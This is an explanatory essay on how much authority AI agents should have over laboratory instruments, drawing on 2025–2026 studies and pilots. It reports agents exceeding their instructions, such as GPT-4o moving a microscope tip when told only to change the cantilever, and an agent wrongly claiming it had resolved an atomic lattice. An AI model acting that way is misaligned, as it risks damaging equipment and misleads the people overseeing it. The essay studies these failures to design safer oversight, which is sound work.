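# Advising or acting: how far AI agents should control laboratory hardware

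## What it means for an AI agent to advise or to act in a laboratory

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools, receives the results and continues until a task is done. Scientists use agents to read instruments, interpret data and plan the next experiment, and some laboratories now also let agents send commands to equipment. An agent that recommends a hotter reaction is giving advice, while one that turns up the heater is performing an actuation, which is any command that changes the physical state of equipment or a sample, such as by moving, heating, opening or energising it. Both agents may use the same model and reach the same conclusion from the same data, but the recommendation changes the reaction only if someone acts on it.

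Laboratory automation is older than language models. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and machines carry them out in repeated cycles, often without a language model. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2025, revised 2026) cites 2020 work in which a mobile robot, guided by a statistical search method, ran 688 chemistry experiments over eight days. Programmers of such systems decide beforehand which quantities the search may vary. A language model, however, can write any command its tools accept, in any order, including sequences the tools' builders did not foresee. Deciding how much authority to give an agent is therefore harder than it was for the older search methods.

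### From text to heat

Suppose a chemist is running a reaction in a heated vessel at 60 °C, and an agent concludes from the latest measurements that 80 °C would work better. The model produces only text, but that text can include a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, such as "set temperature, reactor 1, 80, degrees Celsius". The temperature setting changes only when the program around the model, called the harness, reads the request, checks that a tool of that name exists and runs it. The harness also holds the credentials, so the model's requests take effect only if the harness is able to run them.

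The tool passes the request to the instrument software, where a driver translates the general instruction into messages for one make of device. Temperature controllers often take these messages over Modbus, an industrial protocol for reading and writing numbered memory cells inside a device. Pychron Labs' documentation for its laboratory control software describes Modbus as standard for Watlow and Eurotherm controllers. The driver writes 80 into the cell for the setpoint, the value the controller must reach and hold.

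The controller, a small dedicated computer, runs the heating. It keeps comparing the setpoint with the reading from a temperature sensor and adjusts the heater power to close the gap. It works the same way whether a person or an agent set the temperature. Stopping the agent does not by itself stop the heating. If the agent crashes a second after sending the command, the vessel still climbs to 80 °C and stays there until somebody changes the setpoint.

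The vessel and its contents are at the end of the chain, and the software may have very little information about them. The controller reports the temperature at its sensor, but not which solvent the chemist poured in or whether the stirrer has come loose. A hidden state is a physical condition like these that affects the experiment but that the instrument does not report. For example, the step from 60 to 80 °C is unremarkable in water, but it crosses the boiling point of ethanol, which is about 78 °C at atmospheric pressure. In a sealed vessel, the ethanol would build up pressure even though every number along the chain looked normal.

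An AI agent can act in a laboratory, and not just advise, if it has write access, the ability to send commands that change an instrument's state rather than only read from it. If an agent without write access is badly mistaken about a reaction, the heater stays at 60 °C unless a person acts on the mistake. This boundary is slightly blurred because some measurements are also physical acts. For example, a chromatograph, which separates a mixture so that chemists can identify its parts, uses up a little of the sample every time.

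### The Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for connecting AI agents to physical devices. It centres on a standardised driver with a few basic commands. "Read" fetches a value, such as the current temperature, and "write" sets one. For the reactor, an agent would read 60 and write 80, and the driver would translate these commands for the device.

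An agent using a device for the first time also needs to know what the device is. The MHS driver therefore contains tags where users record, in plain language, facts that the code does not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, which settings are adjustable and which safety limits apply. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor who uses the file to restrict the speeds and angles of a heavy arm.

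Such a file is only as accurate and complete as what people enter. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agents that act outside the chat window, treat MHS as an interface and point out that a common driver cannot infer accurate limits or guarantee that the tags are complete. For example, a laboratory that enters a maximum of 120 °C has described the vessel but left out the ethanol. Outsiders also could not easily judge how strictly the driver enforces its limits. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a technology company's analysis of the launch, the specification was still not public on 29 August, and Anthropic had promised to release it after the preview.

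Agents can reach the driver through the Model Context Protocol (an open standard that connects models to outside tools and data), typed commands on a command line, or code files. Code files make it harder to decide how much authority to give an agent, because it can chain many driver commands into a script that runs faster than the model could reason and without going back to it. Anthropic describes Claude repeatedly adjusting a laser and checking the beam through a camera, then writing a script that aligns the laser with a single command. A person can read and test such a script before it runs, which is an advantage over a model that improvises at every step, but approving that one command may trigger hundreds of actuations.

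### Levels of autonomy

Kumar and colleagues sort laboratory systems into five operational levels to distinguish tools such as a chat window with a chemistry database from autonomous laboratories.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L1, advisory | Proposes information or procedures | Select and carry out every action |
| L2, tool-augmented computational | Calls software, databases or code, with no physical actuation | Carry out the physical work |
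| L3, supervised physical execution | Generates procedures that control equipment | Authorise key steps or resolve exceptions |
| L4, closed-loop bounded autonomy | Selects and runs experiments within a predefined safe domain, using automated measurements and feedback | Define the domain beforehand |
| L5, extended autonomous research | Reformulates plans, recovers from failures and pursues multi-stage objectives | Intervene little, and keep explicit safety, resource and access controls in place |

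For hardware, the large step is from L2 to L3, because an L2 system can write code and run simulations without operating any laboratory equipment. The definition of L3 does not specify which steps count as key, so one L3 laboratory may require a signature for every temperature change and another only for the start of a run. No level on the scale, not even L5, describes an agent without controls.

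Zhu and Cai doubt that any single level is enough. One system may plan novel experiments but need a person to carry samples across the room, while another runs an instrument around the clock on a fixed protocol, and it is not obvious which is more autonomous. They would rather have each laboratory state separately who chooses the goal, who converts it into actions, which constraints hold outside the model and who is responsible for unexpected consequences. The objection seems right for anyone who has to grant permissions, because permissions apply to individual commands. The same agent might change the stirrer speed freely, ask before heating and have no way to operate the gas valve. The levels are still useful for describing a laboratory as a whole.

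### Three designs for one request

A laboratory can choose among three basic designs for each command. Each design handles the request to heat the reactor from 60 to 80 °C differently.

In an advisory-only design, the agent reads data and makes recommendations but has no technical way to operate the hardware. It reads a temperature of 60 °C, looks at the results and sends the chemist a note proposing 80 °C, with reasons. The chemist then decides whether to enter the new temperature at the controller. Telling the agent in its prompt not to touch the heater does not make a design advisory, because the model may misinterpret or misapply the instruction, as *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) explains. That paper favours a dedicated gateway between the agent and the control system, which exposes a named list of channels and makes them read-only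 by default.

Per-command approval means that a person must approve each state-changing command the agent prepares before it runs. For example, the agent issues a complete tool call to set reactor 1 to 80 °C, and the software holds the call and shows the request to the chemist. If the chemist clicks to approve, the driver writes the new setpoint. To change it to 85 °C an hour later, the agent has to ask again. InstrMCP, the system behind *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), puts this consent dialog inside the notebook program where the experimenter and the agent work together. *PUDA* (2026), which describes another link between agents and laboratory machines, suggests a similar pause before commands that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or consume samples.

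With pre-approved limits, a person sets bounds in advance, and the agent may act within them without asking each time. For example, the chemist approves setpoints between 50 and 90 °C for this reaction for the next eight hours. When the agent requests 80 °C, ordinary code confirms that the value is in range and sends it on, and the chemist may learn of the change only from the log. The same check rejects a request for 95 °C. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) presents PhysKit, a toolkit for physics experiments that includes such a check. The user and the agent define an allowed range for every setting, and PhysKit rejects any experiment that omits a setting or contains a value outside its range. Experiments that pass go to the laboratory's existing control program, which contains no language model.

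Now put ethanol in the vessel. Under the advisory-only design the chemist has a chance to remember the solvent while reaching for the controller. A consent dialog gives the chemist a similar chance, though it may show nothing except a temperature. Pre-approved limits let the 80 °C through unless whoever set the range had thought about ethanol that morning and capped it at, say, 70. The human judgement comes earlier in that design, and it has to cover cases that have not yet arisen. (All three designs still need interlocks, protective devices or circuits that block or stop a dangerous action whoever or whatever requested it.)

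If the vessel holds water and the agent is right about 80 °C, pre-approved limits work better at two in the morning because the agent can raise the temperature itself. The advisory-only design and per-command approval both leave the reaction at 60 °C until somebody wakes up, so the laboratory loses a night's work to an unnecessary precaution.

### How far laboratories have gone

By late 2026, agents were working on real instruments under pre-approved limits. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent at the University of Toronto control over measurements on a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The task was to find which of six oxidant systems produced the most azo compound, the coupled product of an orange dye precursor, across 28 small reactions. A researcher approved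 the objective, the method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the samples the agent could use, and separately switched on agent execution. Before execution was switched on, the software blocked the agent's request to inject.

Several programs check each request in the Toronto system before it reaches the instrument. The agent's own process checks it against the approved limits and the emergency-stop state, a second service confirms that the sample exists, and a third, next to the instrument, checks the method against an approved list and confirms that the machine is free. During one period of 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. Its final ranking of the oxidants matched the one from a conventional scripted analysis. But its authority was narrow, and a bad choice within those limits would mostly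 have wasted sample and instrument time, which is much less serious than a bad choice about a heater.

Other laboratories operate on a larger scale. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix, bake and scan powders through the night, and when a rack jams, work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The same article describes an OpenAI agent that worked through more than 36,000 reactions in Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent compared with a published benchmark. A US national laboratory now has a $47 million Ginkgo system. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced funding for 20 teams to build a network of remotely accessible, AI-enabled laboratories, as Kumar and colleagues note.

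Most of this fits L4, with people on call for the exceptions. Zhu and Cai, whose survey runs to the end of August 2026, conclude that self-driving laboratories have proved feasible within bounds but have not yet proved reliable when left unattended in open-ended settings. Limits on hardware such as a furnace also don't catch problems with the science. The A-Lab's 2023 paper on new materials needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

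### Why the question became practical

For many laboratories the choice between advising and acting stayed theoretical, because connecting an agent to the instruments took too much work. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes a typical laboratory as having machines from several vendors and eras, with connections that range from old serial ports to proprietary protocols, and often needing a purpose-built driver for each new device. Anthropic, the developer of MHS, estimates that integration usually takes weeks, if not months, and that MHS reduces this to hours or minutes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who were early users, came close to that estimate. According to noze, they wrote the drivers and the coordinating software for their set-up in about eight hours, where a vendor would usually take several weeks. Not every laboratory can expect the same, because some existing equipment has no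 programming interface and cannot connect to MHS out of the box (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*).

An engineer who spent a month writing a driver had to decide which commands to expose and over what range, and the delay happened to give colleagues time to object. When a student can connect a heater in an afternoon, the agent may have write access before anyone has discussed whether it should. With MHS, the driver takes its safety limits from a description that may itself come from a conversation with an agent, so someone who knows the reactor needs to check those limits before the first "write".

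## How agents fail when they operate instruments

An agent in charge of a heated reactor could fail in four different ways. It could misdiagnose a physical problem, for example by attributing rising pressure to a faulty gauge when the solvent is boiling. It could lack safety knowledge, such as the boiling point of ethanol. It could depart from its instructions by opening a valve when its task was only to control the temperature. Or it could respond to a bad result by repeating the step that caused it, such as adding more heat to a mixture that is foaming because it is already too hot. These failures need different remedies, because a better model may know more about ethanol but would still lack a pressure reading if the reactor had no pressure gauge.

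*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these failures, along with some clear successes, on a single instrument. The Boston College researchers gave agents a job that normally takes an expert hours.

### A microscope with an invisible tip

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. As the tip sweeps back and forth, the instrument builds up an image that can resolve single atoms. The quality of the image depends on the last few atoms of the tip. If two points stick out instead of one, every feature appears twice. Experimenters therefore "condition" the tip before they measure anything, by applying a short voltage pulse or pressing the tip gently into the sample, and then take a new image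 to see whether that helped.

The microscope displays its voltage, current setpoint and scan area, but not the arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip, which matters more than any of them. Experimenters can only infer this hidden state from the images. The effect of each action is also uncertain. The same pulse may sharpen the tip, blunt it or leave a cluster of atoms stuck to it, and nobody can predict which. A heater is much more predictable, since a setpoint of 80 °C normally produces a temperature close to 80 °C. Someone conditioning a tip has to expect that a sensible step will sometimes damage it.

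Cheng and colleagues also distinguish between hidden states that an agent knows to look for and those it doesn't. An agent may know that tips sometimes have two points and look for doubled features. But it may not suspect that a motor has jammed until the measurements stop making sense, and even then it has to think of the right explanation.

The agents worked through a harness called Quailbot, which offered four commands: read a parameter, set it, ramp it from one value to another, or start a named action. Quailbot checked every command against a list the operator had written. After each change, it sent back new measurements, so the agent did not have to remember to check.

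A human operator then trained the agent as an apprentice. At first it had to ask permission before acting, and later it got more freedom. It learned to pulse the tip, to "shake" it by pressing it repeatedly into the surface, and to tell dirt on the sample from a defect in the tip. Some of the corrections concerned effects that were not obvious from the readings alone. In the final training run, the agent used a ramp to reach the strength it wanted for each shake. This made the shakes far longer than planned, and the operator had to step in. The run produced a good tip after two human messages.

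By the end of the experiments, the agent's memory held 40 entries. One records that a sequence of motor steps is safe on this sample, an iron telluride crystal, but dangerous on another. If an agent working on a new sample recalled only that the steps were safe, it could cause a crash.

### Two runs without help

For the first unattended run, the researchers deliberately spoiled the tip and gave the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, only a starting prompt. It finished in 70.8 minutes. It chose a gentler version of the shake than the one it had learned. When a half-finished scan revealed a bump rising towards the tip, it withdrew the tip. Later, when an area it expected to be clean contained debris, it lengthened its moves across the sample by 50 percent and found a better site.

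A human expert judged the final image, because the agent's own report of success was not enough. The researchers also calculated a score from the image's Fourier transform, in which a regular lattice of atoms appears as four sharp peaks. The score is the average height of those peaks above the background, divided by the background's typical spread. It rose from 20.7 to 295.4. (The researchers treat the score as an aid to judgement and set no pass mark.)

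The second run used Claude Opus 5, a different tungsten tip and a damaged microscope. The motor that carries the tip across the sample had jammed, a fact included in the prompt. The agent made four short moves of between 200 and 500 steps and checked the result after each, whereas runs with the motor working had used more than a thousand steps at a time. It also applied two identical 5-volt pulses, each lasting a millisecond. The first turned the tip into a cluster of points, and the second sharpened it. After 116 minutes the agent delivered a tip that scored 79.5 and passed the expert's inspection.

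Cheng and colleagues argue that a scripted sequence could not do this job, because the outcome of a pulse can't be known in advance. That seems right for a fixed list of steps, though earlier systems conditioned tips automatically, using image classifiers and control policies trained for the purpose. The language models added the ability to process a sentence about a jammed motor and revise the plan in response. The two successes, both on one microscope, show that agents can cope with a hidden state when they have information about what to look for, but they don't establish a success rate.

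### Noticing a problem without finding its cause

The jam had first appeared in an earlier run, and nobody told the agent about it then. The agent noticed that something was wrong and guessed that the motor had moved the tip off the crystal and onto the glue holding it in place, so it ordered longer moves. It later concluded that the number of steps it had commanded did not show how far the tip had moved, and that the tip's position was therefore unknown, but it did not identify the jam.

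The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a common fix. The agent sent three commands of 2,000 steps each in the same direction. The researchers later compared the positions of impurities in the images before and after, and found that the tip had moved about 6.5 nanometres. That is roughly a thousandth of a nanometre per step, far less than the width of an atom. The control software had accepted 6,000 steps and the tip had hardly left the spot. (The agent still finished the task in the end, and the expert approved the image.)

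A laboratory that logs only commands would have had a seriously false record of that run. The agent's own live scans contained evidence of the movement, but someone had to think to compare them, as the researchers did to get the true distance.

In a harder test, the operator deliberately bent a tungsten tip, as can happen by accident during loading, and put it in the microscope without telling the agent. Early on, the agent reported that it had resolved the lattice, but the operator rejected the claim. The agent later got a stable tip over a clean area but still could not see the atoms. The current kept jumping to 3 nanoamperes, which normally means that the tip has hit the sample, but the jumps occurred over smooth areas rather than over debris. The agent noticed this mismatch and suggested that the cause was a persistent second point on the tip. It stopped after trying every procedure it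 knew.

The agent never worked out that the tip was bent. The human operator, who had bent the tip and so knew the cause, then took over but could not get a full lattice image either, and that attempt scored 46.0. Cheng and colleagues accept that the data may not have been enough to distinguish a bent tip from other possible causes. The agent's guess had some basis, since a bent tip may well touch the surface somewhere other than its end. A photograph of the tip before loading would have shown the bend in seconds.

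In a third case the agent's advice was probably wrong. With a fresh, straight tip in place, it worked for 222 minutes and found every area within reach full of impurities. It stopped and recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder 120 degrees by hand, which exposed a new part of the crystal. The agent then finished in 29 minutes with one mild shake and no pulses. The tip had perhaps been nearly ready all along, and the obstacle was the dirty surface. No software command could turn the holder, and nobody had mentioned turning it to the agent.

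This kind of error also does harm when the agent only advises. A colleague who trusted the recommendation would have removed a good tip from the microscope.

Other laboratories have met similar problems. Cheng and colleagues cite a trapped-ion experiment in which people had to tell an agent to reconsider a failing approach, and a diamond-based quantum sensor on which an agent could overlook how a small calibration error affected the next measurement. They also cite a success, in which an agent aligning a sample for X-ray work found and corrected an unexpected motor offset. Agents built on 2026 models seem to notice many anomalies but to be much less reliable at naming the cause, especially one that nobody has taught them about.

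### Retries that make things worse

When an operation on an instrument fails, the attempt may have altered the sample, so retrying is riskier than it is in ordinary software. A failed web request has usually changed nothing, and the next one may well succeed.

In an early trial of MHS, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used Claude with a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader to automate a routine test that measures how much protein a sample contains. Protein solutions are viscous and form bubbles, which distort the volume the pipette draws up and interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface. When a bubble triggered an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings. According to noze, which summarises the company's account, this stirred the liquid further and produced more bubbles.

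Anthropic acknowledges that Genentech's researchers had to guide Claude to see the foaming as a physical failure rather than a software bug. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, also reports that human experts had to intervene. The error code was accurate, as far as anyone has reported, but it did not mention bubbles, and Claude treated it as it might treat an error in a program.

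After the researchers explained that bubbles had caused the error and that the remedy was to use a clean well and mix less, Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson was added to a set of reusable instructions. The rest of the pilot went fairly well. Claude recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up pipette tips or detect fluid. It also settled on flow rates of about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, which Genentech's automation experts found reasonable.

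elmerdata.ai, in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay on the pilots, observes that retrying is often the right response to a failed operation. A rule against all retries would therefore have blocked Claude's good recoveries together with the bad one. The difference lay in what the first attempt had done to the liquid, which the agent could not see and did not think about.

The Boston College researchers also saw repetition when they gave a deliberately weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, the same jammed motor and prompt as Claude Opus 5. It began with moves of 200 and 500 steps, in line with the prompt's warning, but then repeatedly ordered moves of 1,000 to 3,000 steps. Its log contains no other adjustment to the jam, and it never delivered a usable tip.

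Both models knew about the jam, so missing information does not explain the gap between them. The stronger model seems to have been better at changing how it worked in response to a warning, although one run of each model is thin evidence. Genentech's experience suggests that stronger models can still repeat a harmful step when nobody has told them what is physically wrong.

### Faults that a simple check can catch

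Carnegie Mellon University's pilot of MHS had a better outcome, partly because the researchers chose faults that equipment can detect. Their set-up included a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, spread across three computers. They introduced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unresponsive device and an active emergency stop. noze reports that the system blocked all six before any device moved.

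Each of these six conditions can produce a signal that ordinary code can check before a movement, such as a camera image showing that a plate is missing or a status message showing that a reader is busy. None of them resembled foam in a well or a bent tip. The result may therefore reflect the checks built around the model more than the model's own judgement.

Six faults is also a small sample. Even if the researchers had picked the faults at random from everything that can go wrong in their laboratory, a system that catches only 61 percent of faults would block all six about one time in twenty.

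The agent then ran the experiment itself, a dose-response curve, which measures how an effect changes with concentration, using a coloured dye in place of a real drug. The first run used a top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre, and the readings saturated at the high end, so the curve fitted the data poorly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration to 100 and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate, which gave a good fit. Nobody intervened, and the team reported working about three times faster than before.

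elmerdata.ai concedes that an expert would probably have made the same choice, but objects that the published account omits who decided that the agent could use up another plate or change the concentrations, and what limits were set. The answer hardly matters with a dye, but it would matter a great deal if the discarded plate had held the last of a patient's tissue.

### Doing more than the instructions allow

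Some of the clearest evidence that agents exceed their instructions when operating an instrument comes from a study that is now old, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers connected agents to an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip on a flexible arm called a cantilever. Their agent, AILA, wrote Python scripts that moved the microscope directly. They tested it on 100 tasks, ranging from simple operations to experiments with several stages of measurement and calculation.

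The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all long superseded. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 65 percent of attempts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in about a third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made errors in 51.7 percent of attempts and Llama in 60.7 percent. Many of these errors were harmless to the microscope. For example, Claude often sent tasks to the wrong one of AILA's two specialist agents, and other models wrote code that did not run.

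GPT-4o's departures from its instructions were more worrying, and Mandal and colleagues put the rate of these errors at 15 percent. In one case they told it only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip in ways that could have damaged the instrument. In another, they asked for an image and a friction measurement, and it did further things they had not requested. They call this "sleepwalking" because the agent seemed to follow remembered routines instead of the request. Sometimes the final answer was still correct, so a test that scored only results would have missed the problem.

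AILA also did useful work. In one experiment it tuned the microscope's feedback settings over 15 rounds and 45 images. Good settings make the forward and backward passes of the tip agree, and AILA raised their similarity from between 0.39 and 0.77 to above 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. It also estimated the number of layers in a graphene flake and used the shape of a dent to identify the type of tool that made it. More detailed prompts gave more reliable results, which is a problem for a laboratory where busy people type short ones.

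Mandal and colleagues divided the microscope's functions into general and critical operations. Even a small coding error in a critical operation, such as laser alignment or thermal calibration, could seriously damage the instrument, so they withheld the documentation for those functions from AILA and reserved them for trained people.

It is unclear how far sleepwalking has declined in newer models. None of the unexpected conditions that Cheng and colleagues list involves an agent moving the tip against instructions. But Quailbot rejected any command outside the operator's list, and the agents had gone through an apprenticeship, so a few orderly runs cannot show what the same models would attempt without the list or the apprenticeship. Newer models write far better code than GPT-4o did, which removes many of the errors in the 2025 results but also makes an unrequested action more likely to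 run without error.

### What models know about laboratory safety

An agent that follows its instructions exactly can still be dangerous if it does not recognise a hazard. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* presents LabSafety Bench, a set of written tests of this knowledge. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, from which 3,128 further tasks are drawn. Models have to identify hazards, assess risks and predict what will happen if somebody does the wrong thing.

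The benchmark's creators conclude that current models fall far short of the reliability that safe laboratory work needs. They also warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which fluent answers lead researchers to trust unsafe advice. Gaulin's *New AI Safety Benchmarking Reveals Major Risks in Experimental Decision-Making* reports that many of the leading models struggled with realistic scenarios. Multiple-choice questions are easier in one respect, because they name the danger among the options, whereas nobody provides such a list in a real laboratory.

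Benchling, which sells software to laboratories, tested more recent models on its own benchmark of practical laboratory reasoning. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the protocol part, with 59.2 percent, followed by GPT-5.6 with 47.1 percent and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with 45.7 percent. The wrong answers tended to sound sensible. Models treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, ignored calibration, or missed a small change in technique that would ruin the experiment.

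These scores suggest that mid-2026 models still had considerable gaps. They don't show how much models have improved since LabSafety Bench, because the two tests have different questions and Benchling's covers much besides safety. Benchling attributes the gaps to training data, since published papers report clean results and seldom describe the messy work that led to them. That explanation fits the bubbles at Genentech rather well.

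Scores on written tests are also a poor guide to how well an agent will operate an instrument. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done better than the other models on questions about materials science, but did clearly worse than GPT-4o when Mandal and colleagues had it operate a microscope. Conversely, Claude Opus 5 prepared a working tip on a damaged microscope despite getting about two-fifths of Benchling's protocol test wrong. To find out whether an agent can run its furnace, a laboratory has to test the agent on that furnace or something very similar.

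### Better models or better sensors

When two physical conditions produce identical readings, no model can use those readings alone to tell them apart. A model can only suggest another measurement that would separate them, if the instrument can make one. Cheng and colleagues therefore want instruments to expose more diagnostic information, and point out that a common interface such as MHS can pass on only what the instrument measures.

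An agent that receives an image of bubbles has a much easier problem than one that has to deduce them from an error code. elmerdata.ai and noze describe a case at Tetsuwan Scientific, another company in the MHS pilots, where a camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagent. The system looked for equipment that could help and sent a message asking a person to take the material to a centrifuge, which spins samples to separate them. At Genentech, the agent had an error code and tried again. The two cases differ in other ways, and Claude might have needed coaching even with a picture of the foam.

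People miss hidden states too. Tetsuwan ran 9,143 dispenses to study how precisely its machines handle liquids, and found that about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. According to elmerdata.ai, the effect is well known, but its size surprised the company. The remedy was in the experiment's design, which included dispensing in random order so that evaporation would not be mistaken for a property of the pipette. Even a capable agent could have drawn a neat but wrong conclusion from the original data.

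Human operators can walk over to an instrument, look at it and turn the sample holder by hand, an advantage that has little to do with intelligence. An agent needs a camera to see the instrument and a motor to turn the holder, and each added motor is another part it can move wrongly.

Sometimes the laboratory deliberately withholds a control that the agent needs. The microscope's software could have raised the jammed motor's drive voltage by 10 volts, as the operator later did, but the researchers had disabled that command for safety. Their caution was reasonable, since the agent believed at that stage that the tip was sitting on glue. But with the command disabled, the agent could not have applied the usual fix even if it had diagnosed the jam correctly.

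## Sorting laboratory actions by what the agent may do

An agent's capability is what it could do with an instrument if every command were available to it, and its authority is what the laboratory's software and wiring allow it to do. The agent on the jammed microscope was probably capable of raising the motor's voltage once it knew about the jam, but it had no authority to do so. An agent with more authority than capability, such as a weak model with full control of a furnace, is more dangerous.

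An agent's authority does not grow automatically as models become more capable; somebody has to change it. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, separate authority from capability in an experiment on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in a vacuum. Their agent may write any program, but separate software allows or blocks each one according to what it would do to the hardware. The system is designed so that the agent cannot gain extra access by writing a cleverer program.

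A laboratory can set an agent's authority by sorting every command an instrument accepts into four classes. The agent may send commands in the first class freely, those in the second within pre-approved limits, and those in the third only after a person approves each one. The laboratory withholds the fourth class, so the agent cannot send those commands at all. Most instruments need more than one class. For example, an agent might be allowed to set a heater to 50 °C by itself but need a person's approval to set it to 80 °C.

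### Listing the commands

The laboratory should compile the list of commands from the driver and the manual, because people working from memory forget rarely used commands, some of which are powerful. Many instruments accept commands that clear an alarm, change a safety limit or overwrite a calibration. The laboratory should withhold these from the start, since a limit doesn't effectively restrict an agent that can change it. Some drivers also have a command that passes any raw message to the device, and this should be classed with the most dangerous message it could carry.

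Someone who knows the instrument should write each command's physical effect beside it, since the name can mislead. As elmerdata.ai points out, a "read" command may start a measurement that exposes a specimen. Taking an image with a fluorescence microscope, for example, shines light on the sample and gradually bleaches the dye.

Commands that have the same effect also need to be sorted together, because an agent barred from one could use another. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which agents plan and run DNA experiments. When one experiment needed a heater that another was using, the agents rewrote the procedure for a thermal cycler, a machine that heats and cools samples on a programme. Such rescheduling cut the time for three simultaneous requests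 from 473 minutes to 304. But if the laboratory had barred the agents from using the heater and not the cycler, they could still have heated the sample.

Anything missing from the list should count as withheld, including commands that arrive with a software update.

### Six tests

The laboratory should consider possible injury first because it can decide a command's class by itself. If a wrong command could hurt someone, neither the agent's judgement nor a colleague's approval is enough protection. The laboratory should fit an interlock that prevents the injury and then reassess the command, or withhold the command from the agent if no interlock can prevent the injury. The class can depend on the room, since a robot arm that could hit someone at an open bench may be unable to do so behind a locked screen.

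Reversibility depends on whether somebody can restore the earlier state, and how quickly. Stirrer speed is easy to restore. A temperature change is only partly reversible, because the vessel cools down again but a product that decomposed at 80 °C can't be recovered. Some actions can't be undone, but the damage they cause can be repaired. On the Boston College microscope, one voltage pulse ruined the tip and a second, identical pulse sharpened it, so recovering from the bad pulse took minutes and didn't require a new tip.

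The estimate of damage should cover the worst credible outcome, including repairs, lost instrument time and harm to the sample. Limits on the machine may not protect the sample. elmerdata.ai notes that an agent can use up a unique sample, or spoil the comparison an experiment was meant to make, even when every device stays within its range.

The sorting should also consider whether the result of a command can be observed. A temperature sensor shows whether a heater worked, but the jammed microscope motor accepted 6,000 steps while the tip hardly moved. Biology has many such failures. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups. If a pipette delivers half the intended volume, nobody may find out until the results look strange days later. When a command's result can't be observed,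 the laboratory needs a new sensor or a person to inspect the result.

The fifth test is whether a numerical bound captures the danger. A range of speeds usually does for a stirrer, but a bound doesn't work for a valve, because "open" is not a number and the danger depends on what is behind the valve. Some dangers appear only when values are added together. Wang and colleagues describe several channels that feed one laser beam, where the laboratory has to write a separate limit for their combined power. Bounds can also apply to quantities of material, such as three plates a night. This is useful because permissions to judge a measurement poor, to use another plate and to change the concentrations are separate, as elmerdata.ai argues, and a laboratory may want to grant only some of them.

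The last test compares the time before damage occurs with the time someone needs to respond. A large vessel may take ten minutes to warm by 20 °C, which gives someone time to respond to an alarm. Excess voltage can destroy a detector in milliseconds, so any protection has to act before the command reaches the detector. Sometimes waiting for a person causes the damage, so an agent that detects rising pressure should be able to turn the heater down without waiting for approval.

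A laboratory can then place each command by working down these steps and stopping at the first that applies:

1. Withhold the command if it could injure someone despite the interlocks, or if it changes a limit or an alarm.
2. Leave it free if its worst effect is cheap, visible and easy to reverse.
3. Allow it within limits if a numerical bound captures the danger and the agent can see the result.
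4. Have a person release it if that person can obtain the missing information and the process can wait.
5. Withhold it otherwise.

Here is how that might work for a reactor containing ethanol, using invented numbers. The vessel has a condenser and a relief valve, so boiling would ruin the batch but not burst the glass.

| Command | What decides the class | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Read temperature and pressure | Changes nothing | Free |
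| Turn on the lamp above the vessel | Cheap, visible and reversible | Free |
| Set stirrer between 200 and 600 rpm | The range captures the danger | Within limits |
| Set temperature between 20 and 70 °C | Stays below ethanol's boiling point and changes slowly | Within limits |
| Draw 1 ml for analysis, up to six times a night | Uses up the mixture, but a count caps the loss | Within limits |
| Set temperature between 70 and 90 °C | The safe value depends on the solvent, which no sensor reports | Released by a person |
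| Add the second reagent to a €1,500 batch | Irreversible, and the right moment depends on the mixture's appearance | Released by a person |
| Open the hydrogen valve | Could injure someone | Withheld |
| Reset the over-temperature alarm | Removes a protection | Withheld |

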